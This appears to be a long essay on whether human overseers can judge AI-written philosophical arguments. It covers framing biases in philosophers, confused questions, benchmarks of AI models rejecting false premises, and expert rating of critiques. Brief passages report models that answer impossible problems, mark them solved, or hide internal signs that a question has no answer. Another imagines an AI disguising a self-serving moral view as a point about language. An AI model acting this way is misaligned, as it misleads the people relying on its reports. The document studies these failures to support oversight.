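The 2015 participants also answered a version of a famous question by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease is expected to kill 800 people. Program A will save 200 of them. Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Both programs save 200 people on average. Other participants read the same kind of choice described in terms of deaths, with 600 people who "will die" under Program A.

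Among philosophers, 32 percent chose the gamble when the question was about saving people and 79 percent when it was about people dying. The figures for other academics were 43 and 83 percent. The wording shifted philosophers' choices by 47 percentage points and the other academics' by 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Philosophers who knew about this kind of effect were no less subject to it.

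The psychologist David Mandel has argued that the usual answers may be rational. People might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "600 people will die" to mean that at least 600 will. On that reading, Program A is better in the first version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts would know the numbers were meant to be exact. They also note that the preference for or against the gamble was weaker when the same wording appeared second, although its meaning had not changed.

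This weakness isn't unique to philosophers. Reyna and colleagues found in 2014 that intelligence analysts, who assess uncertain evidence for a living, were more susceptible to the effect than college students, so experience in a demanding intellectual job evidently doesn't guarantee protection.

### A more mixed result

Joachim Horvath, Alex Wiegmann and Karina Meyer reported in 2020 that philosophers' moral verdicts also change when experimenters add irrelevant options to a case. Horvath and Wiegmann then tested five biases in one preregistered experiment on moral philosophers and laypeople. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann 2021), a guest post for Daily Nous, describes the results.

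In one of their cases, a man named Carl sees a shark swimming toward five swimmers. He could attract it by making loud noises, but it would then kill a fisherman on the way. Participants rated how far they agreed that Carl should make the noises. For half of them, the statement added that the five swimmers would be saved, and for the others it added that the fisherman would be killed. All participants had already read both facts in the description of the case.

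Across all five cases combined, the framing influenced both philosophers and laypeople. The effect was larger for laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the cases were analysed separately, framing clearly affected philosophers only in the disease case, and laypeople in both the disease and shark cases. Under a looser statistical test, laypeople showed bias in four of the five cases and philosophers in three.

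Horvath and Wiegmann concluded that moral philosophers have a real advantage in some cases. When Schwitzgebel asked how secure this finding was, Wiegmann replied that the advantage on the disease question would remain significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but the advantage on the shark case would not. He still expected the shark result to replicate. The disease result is also hard to reconcile with the 2015 experiment, where philosophers were, if anything, slightly more swayed by the wording than other academics. Schwitzgebel wondered whether the discrepancy came from sampling error or from differences in the materials or participants.

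Even a real advantage on some questions would be of limited use to the hospital. Horvath and Wiegmann note that nobody can work out by reflection alone which biases philosophers share with laypeople and which they avoid. The board has no experimental evidence on whether philosophers are less likely than laypeople to be swayed by a phrase such as "the experiments take nothing from them", which the defense of using pigs appears to rely on heavily.

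A reader of the post questioned whether the wording of the shark case was really irrelevant. Talk of killing might suggest that Carl intends to kill, and acts with that intention are usually wrong. Horvath answered that nothing in the story gives Carl such an intention, so anyone who infers it is misunderstanding the case. Wiegmann allowed that the response might come from a sensible rule of thumb that fails in this case. Their exchange shows that experimenters, too, have to make a philosophical judgment before calling a response biased. They can easily judge that the order of two trolley cases is irrelevant, but many differences in wording are harder to judge.

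### Viewpoint and personality

Tobia and colleagues tested for another possible bias, in which people judge an act differently depending on whether a story has them or somebody else performing it. They found that the change affected philosophers and non-philosophers about equally, but in opposite directions. In a related experiment, Tobia, Chapman and Stich found much the same pattern when participants could smell a cleaning product.

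Opposite effects are odd, and they might reflect either biases particular to philosophers or noise. Noise now looks more likely for the change of viewpoint, since Horvath and Wiegmann included it among their five biases and found no effect in either group. They also mention another failed replication. The evidence against the expertise defense is therefore strongest for order effects and the disease question, and it would be a mistake to count every published bias as equally well established.

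Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, asked whether personality affects people's views on free will even when they know the subject. Their German participants completed a questionnaire on extraversion, read about a world in which earlier events fix everything that happens, and rated whether a person in that world could be free and responsible. Philosophers who think so are called compatibilists.

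Most studies identify experts by their degrees, but this study used a ten-item knowledge test. One item asked whether the trolley problem is about two trains on a collision course. Correct answers earned a point and wrong answers lost one, so guessing gained nothing on average. People who scored higher were less inclined toward compatibilism, and their scores accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in that inclination. Warmth, a component of extraversion, accounted for about another 5 percent, with warmer people more inclined toward compatibilism. Personality had about as much influence as it did among people with no special knowledge.

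This is a small effect, and a test of names and definitions may be a poor measure of philosophical skill. A separate group of 44 philosophy graduate students averaged only 2.9 out of 10. Unlike an order effect, an influence of personality might not show up when the same person is asked twice, because a warm person might give the same verdict every time. Warmth might help people see something true about responsibility, but if it doesn't, several warm overseers could agree with one another for a bad reason.

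### Whether the experiments test the right thing

In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen defends moral philosophers against these studies. He argues that people show expertise with imaginary cases when they consider a case in its theoretical context and alongside related cases, so we have little reason to expect philosophers to be better than anyone else at reacting to an isolated story on a screen. He also thinks the critics underestimate what happens after the first reaction, when philosophers examine their own verdicts and face objections from colleagues.

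The reflection condition in the 2015 experiment partly answers the first point, because participants had to think about arguments and variations. But they did this alone for a minute or two, which is very different from working on a paper for months. No one in these experiments read a critic's reply or had to defend a verdict to a colleague, so the experiments did not test whether this longer process removes the biases. If it does, the skill might depend partly on the process, and one overseer working to a deadline could not count on having it.

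The expertise defense also covers only part of an overseer's work. When a premise depends on a case, as the premise about breeding children does, she needs to judge the case reliably. Checking whether the four pages answer an objection takes a different ability, and philosophers could be good at that even if the wording of a question sways them as easily as it sways everyone else.

### Whether philosophers reason better in general

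There is better evidence that philosophers do well on problems with right answers. Livengood and colleagues (2010) used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems with tempting wrong answers. One asks how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets. The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but many people say 100. People with philosophical training scored higher than people without it at several levels of education.

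The data did not show whether philosophy teaches people to distrust a tempting answer or attracts people who already do. In *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, Prinzing and Vazquez (2024) found that students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course already scored far above the general population on a version of the test, a difference that a week of lectures can't explain. Prinzing and Vazquez also reviewed earlier research and concluded that there was no strong evidence either way about whether studying philosophy improves thinking.

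Nick Byrd, a philosopher who studies reasoning, adds that philosophers still make systematic errors on such problems, and that those who make them tend toward certain philosophical views. This too is a correlation and doesn't show that the errors cause the views.

A smaller study tested skills closer to those overseers use. In 1991 the psychologist Deanna Kuhn found that philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than several comparison groups, including schoolteachers. However, the study included only five philosophy students, and they had already chosen philosophy and gained admission to a graduate program.

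### The largest study of philosophy students

The same two researchers later analyzed a much better set of data in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (Prinzing and Vazquez, 2025). The data covered 649,511 students at 804 American colleges and universities, including 4,843 philosophy majors. The students answered surveys at the start of their first year and the end of their last.

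The records confirm that philosophy attracts good reasoners. The odds of majoring in philosophy were 57 percent higher for each standard deviation increase in a student's score on the verbal part of the SAT, the college admission test. Students who described themselves as more curious and rigorous when they started college were also more likely to choose philosophy. Mathematics scores made no significant difference.

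The researchers then adjusted for these starting points. In effect, they compared philosophy majors with other students who had the same SAT scores on arrival, to see who did better at the end of college on the GRE and LSAT, the graduate and law school admission tests. They adjusted students' descriptions of their own habits in the same way, using first-year answers to the same questions. All results below are adjusted.

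| Measure at the end of college | Philosophy majors compared with other students | Rank among majors |
|---|---|---|
| GRE, verbal | 573 against 540, out of 800 | 1st of 57 |
| LSAT | 157 against 155, out of 180 | 1st of 57 |
| GRE, quantitative | No significant difference | 30th of 57 |
| Self-reported habits of mind, such as curiosity | Higher by 0.24 standard deviations | 1st of 62 |
| Self-reported openness to other views | Higher by 0.21 standard deviations | 6th of 62 |

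If philosophy majors had simply been more ambitious or better at taking tests, they would probably have had an advantage on the quantitative section too, but they had none. Prinzing and Vazquez also looked for signs that only the best philosophy students had taken the later tests, which would inflate the averages, and found none. A second analysis, which weighted students by how likely they were to major in philosophy given their background, produced similar estimates.

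This is good evidence that studying philosophy improves some kinds of reasoning, but it doesn't come from an experiment. Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge that the SAT has no section devoted to logic, so the adjustment may have missed that students who chose philosophy were already good at logic. Philosophy majors were also about three and a half times as likely as others to take the LSAT, and some may have spent years preparing for it. As for the self-reports, students who hear professors praise open-mindedness for four years might become more open-minded or might only learn to describe themselves that way.

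The gains are also moderate. Two more points on the LSAT would help an applicant but wouldn't turn a poor judge of arguments into a good one. The figures cover undergraduates, so they don't show how much a doctorate adds.

Prinzing and Vazquez mention one other study that tried to separate the effect of training from that of selection. Farieta and Delprato (2024) matched Colombian trainee schoolteachers who had studied philosophy with similar students who had not. They found that philosophy improved scores on a test of critical reading, in which people reconstruct and evaluate the arguments in a text. Critical reading is closer to an overseer's work than answering vocabulary questions is. Matching has the same weakness as adjustment, because researchers can only match students on characteristics they have recorded.

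### Teaching the skill directly

Even if a philosophy degree improves reasoning, the evidence that a course in formal logic could do so faster is discouraging. In 1986 Cheng and colleagues found that a 40-hour logic course did not improve undergraduates' performance on the Wason selection task. In one version of this task, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but most people choose E alone or E and 4.

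Argument mapping looks more promising. Students draw an argument as a diagram, with the conclusion at the top, the reasons beneath it and each objection attached to the claim it disputes. A map of the hospital's four pages would put "the experiments do not wrong the pigs" at the top. The two premises beneath it would be that an act wrongs a creature only by making it worse off, and that these pigs are no worse off than if nobody had bred them. Neither premise supports the conclusion without the other. The objection about children would attach to the first premise, and the objection that breeding and experimenting are separate acts to the second. Drawing the map forces a reader to write down the first premise, which the four pages never state.

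In a 2007 review of studies, Claudia Alvarez found that students' critical thinking improved more in courses with plenty of argument-mapping practice than in ordinary philosophy courses. Simon Cullen, Adam Elga and colleagues later tested argument mapping in a Princeton seminar, where students spent a semester mapping arguments from philosophical texts. These students improved more on LSAT logical reasoning questions than a comparison group.

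Students usually choose such courses, so selection is a concern here as well. Testing everyone before and after the course accounts for differences in starting ability but not in motivation, and a keen student may improve more under any method. Practice may also explain the improvement, because students who analyze short arguments every week get far more of it than students in a lecture course. If the skill lasts, the hospital could send an overseer on such a course regardless of whether the diagrams or the practice made the difference.

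### From test scores to judging progress

An LSAT logical reasoning question presents a short argument and might ask which of five statements would weaken it most. Someone who does well on these questions can probably make many of the neutral checks on the four pages, such as finding an unstated premise. But the test writers supply the five statements, and one of them is right. The overseer had to think of the objection about children herself and decide, without an answer key, how much damage it did.

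The bias experiments are further from the overseer's task, because participants judged what someone in a story should do and didn't have to assess any reasoning about it. Steady verdicts can also come from stubbornness. A person who has made up her mind about pigs will give the same answer whatever order the cases come in, and may give the same answer after reading an argument that ought to change it. A test for overseers could include order effects, but it would have to distinguish people who are unaffected by order from those who are also unmoved by good arguments.

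Good results on these tests also don't show that someone knows the existing debate. A candidate could have an excellent LSAT score, judge each trolley case the same way regardless of order or wording, and still accept a defense of animal experiments that specialists answered years ago.

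## Recognising when a question is confused

Some of the questions that a hospital puts to an AI system will be confused, meaning they have no good answer as posed. The LSAT's writers make sure that every question on the test has a right answer, but nobody does this for the hospital's questions.

Suppose the hospital's board asks in which week of its life a laboratory pig becomes a person. One AI system argues for the sixth week, on the ground that memory makes someone a person, and another argues for the twentieth, on the ground that self-control does. An overseer could work out which essay is better argued and still miss the main problem, which is that the question assumes that pigs become persons and that they do so in a particular week. If either assumption is false, both essays are equally mistaken. In that case, the best reply would have been a paragraph explaining that there is no such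 week. If she instead approves the essay arguing for the sixth week, her approval might lead to a rule that lets the laboratories do whatever they like to younger pigs.

Comparing answers does not reveal a faulty assumption in the question, because all the answers share it. A reader who looks for unstated premises might still find it, but she will usually examine the essay rather than the question. She is especially likely to overlook the question's assumptions if she wrote it herself.

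### Four kinds of confusion

The board's question rests on a false presupposition. Another kind of confusion is the category mistake, which the philosopher Gilbert Ryle made famous in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle imagines a visitor who tours Oxford's colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. The visitor expects one more building, but the university is the way these places are organized. Ryle thought philosophers made the same mistake when they treated the mind as a hidden thing inside the body and asked how it moves the limbs.

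Some questions are grammatical but meaningless. Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical positivist, took his best-known example from a 1929 lecture by Martin Heidegger, who had asked how it is with "the Nothing". Carnap argued that Heidegger had mistaken "nothing" for a name. "Nothing is in the box" looks like "a hat is in the box", but logicians write it as "it is not the case that something is in the box". That version contains no name, so there is no object for Heidegger to ask about.

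In a verbal dispute, people agree about the relevant facts and disagree only about a word. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), Chalmers borrows an example from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Does he go around the squirrel? He does if "go around" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it requires getting behind it. Once people separate these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

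One question can be confused in several ways. The board's question about pigs might also depend on what people mean by "person". An overseer doesn't need to classify the fault correctly, as long as she notices it and can explain it to whoever asked.

### Banning the disputed word

Chalmers offers a test for verbal disputes that doesn't require anyone to define the disputed word. He calls it the method of elimination:

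1. Ban the word, along with its synonyms.
2. Ask the people involved to state, in the words that remain, something they still disagree about. It has to be part of the original dispute, so that reasonable people who settled it would also settle the original.
3. If they find such a statement, the dispute was about more than words, and they can continue with the clearer version. If the new statement contains another suspect word, they ban that one too.
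4. If they find nothing, the dispute was probably verbal, unless the banned word expresses an idea too basic to put any other way.

Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about whether the AI system that wrote the four pages "really" understands pain. The overseer asks them what they still disagree about if they can't use "understand", "grasp", "comprehend" or similar words.

| What Ana and Ben might still disagree about | What this means for the overseer |
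|---|---|
| Whether the system can recognize signs of pain in a species that its training data never covered | They have a factual disagreement, which the hospital can test. |
| Whether the system feels anything | They disagree about consciousness, and may be unable to put the issue in simpler terms. |
| Whether the hospital ought to rely on the system's advice about pain | They have a practical and moral disagreement. |
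| Nothing, because both expect good advice and believe that the system feels nothing | Their dispute was verbal. |

In the last case, Ana says that something understands pain if it uses the idea reliably, while Ben reserves the word "understands" for creatures that have felt pain. Chalmers would give them two terms, "understanding-1" for Ana's meaning and "understanding-2" for Ben's. They can then agree that the system has the first and lacks the second. If an AI system wrote a persuasive essay arguing that it really understands pain, the overseer could send the essay back and ask which row of the table it was about.

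Chalmers points out that the sentence people disagree over doesn't by itself make their dispute verbal. Ana and Ben's dispute may be verbal while two of their colleagues, using the same words, disagree about what the system can do. A verbal dispute can also matter. If a law bans experiments that cause "severe suffering", the hospital has to settle what the phrase covers, even when everyone agrees about what happens to the pigs.

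The exception in the fourth step matters in ethics. Chalmers imagines a Kantian and a consequentialist who disagree about which acts are right. If they ban "right", "ought" and every other moral word, they can no longer say what they disagree about, yet the disagreement still seems real. He calls this a bedrock dispute, and suggests that disputes about consciousness and existence may be bedrock too. An overseer who forgot the exception might conclude that whether the hospital may use pigs is only a question about words.

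But anyone losing an argument could claim that a favorite word is bedrock. Chalmers thinks that claim is rarely plausible. If two people agree on everything else about a vehicle and still argue over whether it is a car, they are arguing about the word "car".

### Explaining why the question seems to need an answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human rationality, also recommends banning words. In an example on Read the Sequences, a site that collects his essays, people who all use the phrase "artificial intelligence" may turn out to expect quite different things once they have to describe what they expect without using the phrase.

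In *Dissolving the Question* (2008), on the same site, he asks for more than this. He thinks that someone can prove a question meaningless and remain just as puzzled by it, because the proof leaves unexplained why people felt there was something to ask. His procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Don't answer the question, and don't stop at a proof that it is meaningless.
2. Ask what happens in people's minds that makes the question seem to need an answer.
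3. Explain how that process works, in parts that are not puzzling themselves.
4. Check whether the question still feels open. If it does, the explanation is incomplete.

Yudkowsky's example is whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. Everyone can agree that the air vibrates and that nobody hears anything. He compares the mind to a network in which one central unit stands for a whole category, such as sound, and connects to units for its usual features. The central unit is a useful shortcut because vibrations and hearing normally occur together. In the empty forest there are vibrations without hearing, so the central unit has no correct setting. People then feel that there is a further fact they haven't discovered yet.

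The question of whether AI systems understand may arise in a similar way. In people, fluent speech, good judgment and inner experience usually come together, so the word "understanding" covers them all. An AI system might have only some of them, and people would still feel that it must either understand or not.

Yudkowsky thinks that explaining a belief requires showing how the mind produces it, which he considers much harder than refuting the belief. Suppose people believe in free will because the belief made their ancestors more optimistic and so helped them have more children. This gives a reason why the belief might exist, but it doesn't show how the mind produces it. He leaves explaining the belief in free will as an exercise for the reader.

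However, explaining why people ask a question doesn't show that the question is bad. Many people wonder whether 91 is prime because it is odd, doesn't end in 5 and isn't in the multiplication tables they learned at school. The question is still a good one, and the answer is no, because 7 times 13 is 91.

The last step is also risky when an AI system supplies the explanation. Yudkowsky warns that people can believe they have finished when they have only refuted a mistake. A system that can write a persuasive answer can probably write an equally persuasive account of why the question needs no answer. The overseer might stop feeling puzzled in either case, so this is weak evidence that the account is right.

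### Questions dismissed too soon

The logical positivists had some reason to suspect that many old questions were confused. In 1905 Einstein asked how anyone could establish that two distant events happened at the same time. He found that observers moving relative to one another would give different, equally correct answers. Whether the events were simultaneous had seemed a clear question, but it has no answer until somebody specifies an observer. The positivists hoped to show that much of metaphysics was confused in the same way.

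The logical positivists dismissed some questions that later philosophers took up again, including questions about necessity. They held that necessary truths, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", are true because of what words mean, so they saw no further question about what things themselves must be like. In lectures in 1970, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that water is necessarily H2O, although chemists had to discover this by experiment. If he is right, some necessary truths are not just matters of definition, and it is reasonable to ask which properties a thing must have.

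Carnap argued in 1950 that "Do numbers exist?" has no factual answer when it is asked as a question about reality rather than within mathematics. He thought people should ask instead whether it is useful to talk in terms of numbers. Most philosophers in Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey still took a side on the question.

The positivists' treatment of ethics would have affected the hospital most. Ayer held that a sentence like "stealing is wrong" expresses a feeling and is neither true nor false. He agreed that people could argue about the facts behind a moral view, but on his account there is no truth about whether the experiments wrong the pigs. An overseer who accepted this in 1936 might have rejected the four pages, and any reply to them, without assessing any of the premises. By the 1970s philosophers were writing books about justice and the treatment of animals.

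Philosophers' return to these questions doesn't prove that the positivists were wrong to dismiss them, since philosophers could be repeating an old confusion. Some still think Carnap was right about numbers, and expressivists defend views that developed from Ayer's. Necessity is a better example of a mistaken dismissal, because the philosophers who returned to it learned to distinguish what has to be true from what people can know without observation, and many of their colleagues now use that distinction.

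A mistaken dismissal can also be harder to correct than a mistaken answer. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, notes that if a dispute really is merely verbal, the right response is to declare it over. People who have done that have little reason to look at it again. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* argues that anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal takes on a heavy burden of proof, since philosophers tend to express their views carefully. Chalmers, by contrast, thinks that verbal disputes affect the literature on almost every question of the form "What is X?", although he thinks each debate also has some substance.

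Even an overseer who seldom dismisses a good question as confused can dismiss more good questions than confused ones. Suppose 5 of every 100 questions are confused, and she catches 90 percent of those but also dismisses 10 percent of the good ones. On average, she will dismiss 4.5 confused questions and 9.5 good ones, so about two-thirds of her dismissals will be mistakes. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever confused questions are rare.

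Dismissing a question as confused can also be convenient. An AI system might tell the hospital that speaking of wronging a pig is a category mistake, because only beings that can make moral claims can be wronged. This is a moral view that many people reject, though it looks like a point about language, and it would let the laboratories do as they please. The overseer should ask for as much argument for "the question is confused" as for "yes" or "no".

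### Why nobody has an agreed list

A universally accepted list of confused questions would help overseers. One obstacle is that the same sentence can express a verbal dispute between some people and a real one between others, so a list of sentences would be wrong for some of its users.

Philosophers also disagree about which concepts are bedrock. Chalmers and Daniel Dennett could apply the word ban to "Are mice conscious?" with equal care and reach opposite verdicts. Dennett argued that once people know how a creature discriminates between things, reacts to them and so on, any further question about its consciousness is empty, whereas Chalmers thinks a further question remains. Anyone deciding whether to put this question on the list would have to take a side in one of the main disputes in the philosophy of mind.

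Questions that everyone accepts as confused, such as the one about the squirrel, no longer mislead many people. An overseer needs more help with questions that still seem reasonable, and experts disagree about those.

### How well people detect nonsense

Psychologists have measured how well people notice that an impressive-sounding sentence is meaningless, which is a related ability. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) used websites that combine fashionable words at random to produce sentences such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". They asked 280 university students to rate how profound ten of these sentences were, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very).

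The average rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound, and 27 percent of the students gave an average rating above 3. Students who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test tended to give lower ratings (a correlation of −0.33), as did those with larger vocabularies (−0.37). Taken separately, test scores account for only 11 percent of the variation in ratings, and vocabulary for 14 percent.

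One task in the study used sentences that resemble what Ryle called category mistakes. The students read sentences such as "A rock lives for a long time" and said whether they could be true literally or only metaphorically. Those who took more of them literally also tended to find the random sentences more profound, with a correlation of 0.31. In a second study, of 187 online workers, the correlation was 0.45.

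A person who rates everything as shallow will look good at detecting nonsense. To account for this, Pennycook and colleagues added motivational quotations such as "A wet person does not fear the rain" to their third study. The 114 participants rated the quotations only slightly higher for profundity than the nonsense, with averages of 3.05 and 2.72. The difference tended to be larger among people who did better on a set of reasoning problems (a correlation of 0.23). But in the fourth study, with 232 people, the correlation was only 0.10, which could easily be due to chance. There is good evidence that careful reasoners are less impressed by nonsense, but much weaker evidence that they are better at telling it from ordinary wisdom.

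These results don't show whether philosophers are better at this than other people, because Pennycook and colleagues tested students and online workers, with no separate group of philosophers. Philosophers tend to do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, but correlations this modest are a risky basis for predicting how well they would do at this task. Rating one sentence for profundity is also easier than noticing that a sensible-sounding question from one's own employer has no answer.

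Specialists tended to reject the choice of answers they were given in Bourget and Chalmers's 2009 survey. This is somewhat closer to the overseer's task, but the survey had no group of non-philosophers.

### Whether AI models reject bad questions

An overseer would need this skill less if AI systems reliably pointed out bad questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including questions with false premises or unknown answers. Larger models were little better at declining to answer. Training models to reason through problems made them 24 percent worse at declining on average, even in mathematics and science. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models often show internal signs that a problem has no solution, but their answers don't mention it.

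Peter Gostev's BullshitBench comes closer to testing for confusion. It has 100 nonsensical questions that use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. According to Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, models clearly rejected between 2 and 91 percent of the questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 clearly rejected 48 percent. Both companies have since released stronger models. Giving models more time to reason didn't reliably help and often hurt. Arena suggests that training in reasoning teaches models to try to solve whatever they are given.

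Every question in the test is nonsense, so a model that rejected every question would get a perfect score. Three AI models grade the answers, and they agree about 80 percent of the time. One of the graders, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also has the highest score on the test.

The grading also depends on a philosophical judgment. According to the critique *BullshitBench v2*, one question used the invented legal term "fiduciary intensity". Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that the term was not standard, proposed a definition and answered using it. All three graders gave it zero. That score may be fair, because a busy lawyer could mistake the invented term for a real one. But Chalmers recommends the same approach of giving an unclear word a stated meaning and continuing.

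*PhantomBench* (2026) contains questions about more than 60,000 concepts that don't exist, and larger models and reasoning models often did worse than smaller general-purpose ones. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80 percent of the time. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a small model that runs on a personal device made up answers to 69 percent of questions with false premises but refused only 0.7 percent of the answerable ones. Its problem was failing to recognize bad questions, so making it more cautious about all questions would have been the wrong remedy.

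The most informative test for an overseer comes from engineering, where physics determines whether a question has an answer. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave 12 models problems about steel beams and spinning disks. Some of the beams carried a load that would make them collapse. The models had to say, among other things, how much bending force would remain in the beam after the load was removed, a quantity that has no valid value for a collapsed beam.

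Anthropic's Opus 5 solved all 20 possible beam problems but rejected only one of the 20 impossible ones. It calculated the collapse load accurately when asked for that alone, so poor calculation doesn't explain the failures. In one reply, it said the load exceeded the collapse load, but still gave a figure for the remaining force and marked the problem as solved.

Yang and Wang then wrote new problems and asked only whether the beam could carry the load or the disk could reach the speed. Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and accepted all 40 possible ones, although it had accepted some of the same impossible designs when asked for a full answer. Two newer models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, rejected all 70 impossible designs and none of the possible ones in the main experiments, even without the separate question. GPT-6-Luna wrongly rejected 18 of 38 possible designs.

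An overseer could use this method by asking an AI system whether a question has a good answer before asking for one. Yang and Wang could check each rejection against the known strength of the beam. But if the system told the hospital that there is no week in which a pig becomes a person, the overseer would have to judge for herself whether it was right.

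## Expert ratings of philosophical arguments and counterexamples

Nobody can check a philosophical argument against a known answer, but several qualified people can rate it independently. If they agree more than chance would explain, they are responding to something in the argument, though not necessarily its quality. Two research teams have tried this, one with critiques of philosophical positions and the other with counterexamples to definitions. Both gave AI models the same task, so their results also bear on whether an overseer could leave the judging to an AI.

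### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues built their dataset on the premise that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions. They also think such ratings are useful, because people usually reach philosophical conclusions by constructing and comparing arguments.

The first version of the dataset has 951 critiques of 442 texts that each defend a position. The texts come from books, blogs, students' coursework and other sources, and their topics include ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. AI models wrote about half of the critiques. An expert typically spends 5 to 15 minutes on a short text and its critique, and scores the critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. The table applies these dimensions to the overseer's objection about breeding children for experiments.

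| Dimension | What the rater asks | The objection about children |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? | High, because the defense needs the claim that an act wrongs only those it leaves worse off |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute the claims it attacks? | High, if breeding children for experiments would wrong them |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true? | High, on the same condition |
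| Clarity | Can a careful reader pin down what the critique means? | High, if the overseer spells out the comparison |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing? | None |
| Single issue | Does the critique stick to one problem? | Yes |
| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? | Depends mainly on centrality and strength |

Centrality has a rough numerical meaning. Suppose a text offers two independent reasons for a conclusion. Each has a 50 percent chance of being right, and either would be enough to establish the conclusion, so the conclusion has a 75 percent chance of being true. A critique that refuted one reason would lower this to 50 percent, a reduction of one third, so the critique's centrality is about 1/3.

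Raters multiply centrality by strength to estimate how much of the position a critique refutes. The product matters more than either number, because raters often can't tell which one to lower. Suppose a critic says the laboratory's pens are too small and that this refutes the four-page defense. The pens may well be too small, but the defense hardly depends on their size. One rater might score this as a weak attack on the whole defense (centrality 1, strength 0.1) and another as a successful attack on a detail (centrality 0.1, strength 1), but both get a product of 0.1.

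The rubric also covers cases on which sensible judges might differ. Raters give no credit for strength to an appeal to authority, such as "most philosophers think pigs have rights", or to a point that is already "priced in", meaning that anyone who held the position would obviously know it. A false claim added to a good critique lowers its correctness rating but usually not its strength rating. Raters must judge a critique as if they had never thought of it themselves, so an objection doesn't lose marks for being familiar.

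### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that statements about how things are can't, by themselves, imply anything about how things ought to be. One text in the dataset tries to bridge this gap between "is" and "ought" with an argument about characters from P. G. Wodehouse's novels:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
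3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

Three experts gave overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 to the critique that the argument fails because its first statement already contains an "ought". That statement only reports what Aunt Dahlia thinks, and someone who believed that nobody ought to marry anybody could accept it. The same experts gave 0.95, 1 and 1 to another critique, on which the problem is in the second statement, because it has to mean, among other things, that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

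Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 rated the first critique 0.9. It noted that the first statement describes a belief, but still concluded that the statement contained a hidden moral claim. The two critiques sound similar because the objection in both is that the argument hides an "ought" in its premises. To see that only one of them is right, a judge has to work out what each premise commits a person to.

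Cooper and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of ratings by adding up the differences, with more weight on the dimensions that matter most:

distance = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term stands for the size of the difference between the two ratings. If the human rater finds a critique too unclear to follow, only clarity and the overall score count. On the first Aunt Dahlia critique, Opus 4 and Emery Cooper, the dataset's main rater, differed by 0.9 on the overall score, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, so the distance is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73. Cooper's distances from the other two experts were 0.02 and 0.045.

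Even this much agreement doesn't settle the matter. In 1995 the philosopher Mark Nelson published an argument of this kind as a serious challenge to the gap between "is" and "ought". His argument works only if both premises are purely factual, so the experts who gave the second critique nearly full marks were disagreeing with a professional philosopher.

### Fifty-two critiques and eight hours of discussion

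To find out how far raters agree, Cooper and colleagues randomly selected 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, a fifth rated the first 43, and a sixth rated the first 23. At first, nobody saw anyone else's ratings. The raters then discussed their disagreements, in writing and in two meetings totalling seven or eight hours, and revised their scores. They were told to change a rating only because of a point about the critique, not just because others disagreed.

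Before the discussion, the raters' average distances from the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127. Afterwards they ranged from 0.058 to 0.069. The best AI model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-5, was at 0.169. The comparison slightly favors the experts, because the final average includes their own ratings and not GPT-5's. A fairer test, on a larger part of the dataset, compares each expert's ratings with Emery Cooper's first ratings of the same critiques:

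| Expert | Critiques in common | Expert's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

All three experts were closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was, and none of these results depends on a shared average.

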